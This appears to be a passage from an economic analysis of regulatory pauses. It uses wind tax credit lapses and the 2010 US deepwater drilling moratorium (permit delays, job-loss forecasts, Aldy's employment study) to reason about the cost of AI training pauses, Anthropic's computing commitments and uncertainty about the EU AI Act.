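Companies may also rush to invest before a deadline, as US wind developers did. A federal tax credit paid wind farms for the electricity they generated, but Congress let it lapse several times. To qualify, a wind farm generally had to be running before the credit expired. Developers installed about 1.7 gigawatts in 2003, before one lapse, and about 0.4 gigawatts in 2004. They installed about 13 gigawatts in 2012, when the credit was again due to expire, and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013, although Congress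 renewed the credit in the first days of that year.

This is the reverse of the pattern in Stokey's model. Wind developers knew the credit would end unless Congress renewed it, and if they waited for Congress to decide, they risked losing a credit they could still get. The annual figures also exaggerate the lost investment, since developers completed some projects in 2012 that they would otherwise have finished in 2013.

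### The deepwater drilling halt of 2010

The 2010 US halt on deepwater oil drilling is unusually useful for studying how companies behave during a pause, because officials interviewed them while it was under way. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting the largest oil spill in US history. In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended most drilling in water more than 500 feet deep for six months. The order stopped work on 33 rigs, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Companies could keep producing oil from existing wells.

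Salazar wanted time to improve the safety rules and find ways to contain a runaway well in deep water. The ships and equipment needed to respond to another big spill were also already in use on the first. He could lift the halt early if his department had made enough progress on these problems.

Companies that supply drilling rigs sued over the 2010 federal moratorium on deepwater drilling, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked it. An appeals court refused to restore it because the government had not shown that drilling was likely to resume. On 12 July, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a new order with an end date of 30 November. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), an interagency report published by the Commerce Department, describes these events.

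For almost three weeks, the government could not enforce its halt, yet the court saw no sign that companies were about to resume drilling. They probably expected another order and did not want to begin wells they might have to abandon. This motive is inferred, but it is what the value of waiting would predict.

The government issued new safety rules on 30 September and lifted the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early. The Interior Department's press release *Salazar* (2010) lists further conditions for drilling. Each chief executive had to certify that their company had complied with all the rules, and the company had to show that it could promptly get equipment to contain a blowout. The regulator also planned to inspect every deepwater operation before it resumed.

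The Interior Department was quicker than most governments that have paused a technology. It could write the rules itself and was under strong political and commercial pressure to finish. But companies couldn't go straight back to work, and some called the new requirements a "de facto moratorium".

On 28 February 2011, more than four months after the halt ended, the offshore regulator approved the first deepwater permit since the explosion, according to BOEMRE (2011). The permit let Noble Energy resume work on a well it had left the previous June. The regulator's director had said the first permits would come by the end of 2010, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*.

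*Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, compares how long the regulator took to review permits for new deepwater wells.

| Period | Permits approved | Median review time | Average number of times returned to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to 19 April 2010 | 414 | 20 days | 1.57 |
| 12 October 2010 to May 2011 | 2 | 68 days | 3.5 |
| June to September 2011 | 8 | 32 days | 3 |

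The last two rows contain very few permits. They also leave out any permit a company applied for in one period and received in another, so they probably understate the delay.

The regulator and the companies both contributed to the slow start. The regulator's engineers now had to check detailed drawings of each blowout preventer, the equipment that seals a well in an emergency, and at first they lacked the expertise. They found errors in the drawings, and some companies took up to six months to send corrected ones.

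Greater New Orleans, Inc., a business group, counted an average of 1.3 deepwater permits a month from February 2011, down from 5.8 historically, according to Offshore's *GoM operators still stymied by deepwater drilling permit delays*. In September 2012 the regulator issued seven, matching the monthly average for the three years before the spill. Exploration and development plans still took an average of 113 days to approve, up from 61 historically, Beaubouef reported in *Pace of deepwater permits continues to rise*.

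The official halt lasted about four and a half months, but approvals took nearly two years to return to their old pace. A company that had kept its staff and equipment ready for the official end date would have been ready far too early. Similarly, some researchers' gain-of-function projects stayed paused after the government published its policy in 2026.

### Forecasts of job losses, and what the companies did

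Soon after the halt began, economists, officials and industry groups predicted that it would eliminate thousands of jobs. The table shows some of their forecasts, drawn from Aldy's *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014) and the interagency report.

| Forecaster | Jobs expected to be lost | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana State University economists | 10,000 to 20,000 | Louisiana |
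| Interior Department, internal estimate | About 23,000 | Gulf Coast |
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000 to 46,000 | Gulf Coast |
| John Hofmeister, a former head of Shell | 50,000 | Not specified |
| Federal agencies, September 2010 | 8,000 to 12,000 | Gulf Coast |

Almost all early forecasters assumed that virtually every rig worker would lose their job. The federal agencies made their estimate later, after asking companies what they had done. On 10 September, 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs that had been in the Gulf before the explosion were still there. The agencies estimated that an average of 2,000 of the about 9,700 rig workers would be laid off or leave the Gulf Coast over the six months.

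Companies kept most of their crews because specialized workers would be expensive to replace. They gave some workers other jobs, such as maintaining and upgrading equipment. Most oil companies rented their rigs on long leases and had to keep paying, so they cut spending on supplies and services instead. The agencies expected small suppliers to lose more jobs than large companies because small suppliers had less money to keep idle staff.

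These findings come from confidential interviews with companies that had direct knowledge of just over half the floating rigs, so the findings may not apply to the whole industry. The companies were taking what the agencies called "a wait-and-see approach", but said they could not continue it during a longer halt.

The agencies' forecast is less reliable than their information about the rigs. They expected the halt to cut drilling spending by $1.8 billion. At about $92,000 per job, that would have meant roughly 19,500 fewer jobs. They counted only 40% to 60% of these, because the halt was temporary and clean-up work was replacing some of the lost spending. They acknowledged they did not know precisely how large this adjustment should be.

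David Kreutzer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the reduction unjustified. In *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus* (2010), he pointed out that the same administration had used the full figure to estimate how many jobs its economic stimulus created, although the stimulus was temporary too. He put the loss at 20,000 to 40,000 jobs. His objection about consistency is fair, and subtracting clean-up jobs also makes the figure a poor measure of the halt's own effect. But his estimate came from the same kind of calculation, not from a count of people who had lost their jobs.

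### Why employment rose in Louisiana's oil parishes

Joseph Aldy, an economist at Harvard, later used employment records to compare the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that did the most to support offshore drilling with inland counties in the Gulf states. Employment in the two groups had followed almost the same path before the spill, so the oil parishes should have fallen behind if the spill and the halt had destroyed many jobs.

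In data from January to October 2010, employment in the oil parishes rose by 1.2% relative to the inland counties, or about 3,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 2.0%). When Aldy used data starting in 2008 to account for normal seasonal changes, the effect was close to zero. Wages in the oil parishes were about 2% higher in nearly every version of the analysis.

None of this shows that the halt created jobs, or even that it eliminated none, because Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the halt. In a summary for Resources for the Future, he compares the clean-up to a government stimulus. BP, the oil company responsible for the well, had spent nearly $10 billion on the clean-up by mid-September, more than five times the expected fall in drilling spending. Nearly 50,000 people worked on the spill response, and BP paid boat owners between $1,200 and $3,000 a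 day for each vessel they supplied.

Florida's Gulf coast south of the Panhandle had no drilling to halt and very little clean-up work. Employment there fell by 2.7%, or about 50,000 jobs, and tourism also declined. The comparison suggests that clean-up money protected Louisiana from losses the spill would otherwise have caused.

Aldy tried to isolate the halt's effect on employment by comparing the oil parishes with the rest of the Louisiana coast, which had the spill and the clean-up but much less drilling. Some versions of the comparison suggested that the halt increased employment, and others that it reduced it. Clean-up work was probably concentrated in the oil parishes, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the halt's effect.

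The number of people who asked for help is better evidence. BP set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the halt. In the first round of grants, 347 workers received $5.6 million. That is fewer people than it takes to staff two rigs like the Deepwater Horizon. A second round paid about $5.8 million to 408 workers in supporting jobs such as catering and shipyard work. Some people who lost work may not have qualified or applied, but judging by these numbers, the halt alone seems to have caused fewer layoffs than most forecasters had expected.

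Aldy also suggests that rig owners had a reason to stay because officials kept saying the halt might end early. Moving a rig to another part of the world is expensive and hard to reverse, so uncertainty about the end date may have kept jobs in the Gulf. The official maximum wait of six months probably helped too. A halt with no end date might have persuaded more owners to leave, but the Gulf's experience can't show how many.

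### AI companies' computing contracts

AI companies have much larger bills to pay during a halt than the oil companies did. Anthropic's share-offering documents, amended on 10 November 2026, list $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company must pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

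Anthropic could avoid only some of these payments. The version it filed at the start of November listed $895.4 billion in commitments, of which about $213.8 billion, just under a quarter, was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

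If Anthropic paid the $70.7 billion evenly over the year, about $8.1 billion would fall due during a six-week halt. Its decision to delay pretraining by six weeks would not waste all of that money, because much of the computing power serves customers, and Anthropic can use machines reserved for training to serve more of them or to do safety research. The filings show what Anthropic must pay, but any estimate of the share that a halt in training would waste is a guess.

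The cost of a pause depends on what it covers. Chips barred from training new models can still run existing ones, whereas an idle drilling rig earns its owner nothing from oil. Computing power therefore keeps much of its value under unfavourable rules, which makes it less risky to buy before the rules are known. A halt on selling or running models would be far more expensive for Anthropic than a halt on training, because it would lose revenue while most of its bills continued. A halt on building data centres would leave existing ones running but might delay the computing power Anthropic expects later.

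Some contracts give Anthropic more freedom. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements with SpaceX that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. That notice period is too long to help in a six-week pause but would help in a year-long one. Anthropic also buys short-term computing capacity, which costs more than its long-term capacity, when demand exceeds its long-term supply. The higher price also buys some of the flexibility of waiting to make a long-term commitment.

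Anthropic signed long contracts although nobody knows what American law will require of frontier models in 2030. Pindyck's exception for competition is a likely reason, since a company that waits for the rules may find that rivals have already taken the scarce chips and electricity. The filings don't show whether this was Anthropic's reasoning.

Existing contracts may also change how companies respond to a proposed pause. Anthropic must make most of its payments whether or not it trains a new model. It needs revenue to cover them and may expect new models to bring in more, so it has a financial reason to prefer pauses that are short or let it keep selling its existing models. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose in 2026 fit this description, though both companies gave safety reasons for their design.

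AI companies also have other work for their staff. Anthropic moved staff to alignment and security during its delay, much as drilling companies had their crews maintain equipment. Both kept people they would struggle to replace. Outside workers may be less protected. In the Gulf, small suppliers were the most exposed, and the AI equivalent might be contractors who write training tasks or build data centres. There is no direct evidence yet of how the AI pauses affected these contractors.

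Stokey suggests studying policy uncertainty through event studies, which compare the change in share prices around an announcement with the change in the wider market. Event studies of several announcements about slowing AI could show whether investors expect pauses to hurt the companies involved. A one-day change in one company's share price, such as the rise in Anthropic's when it announced its delay, can't show how investors regard pauses.

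In Europe, uncertainty about the AI Act could either delay products or bring them forward. A company that doesn't yet know the technical standards has a reason to wait before designing a high-risk system, since it might have to redesign it. But the exemption for systems already on sale also gives it a reason to launch before December 2027, much as wind developers rushed to finish before their tax credit lapsed. A company that can adapt its design cheaply will probably launch early, while one that would have to rebuild its product after any significant change may prefer to wait for the standards. Surveys could test this by asking companies which launches and hires they had moved, in which direction, and whether the rules were the reason, which would reveal much more than asking generally whether regulation worries them.
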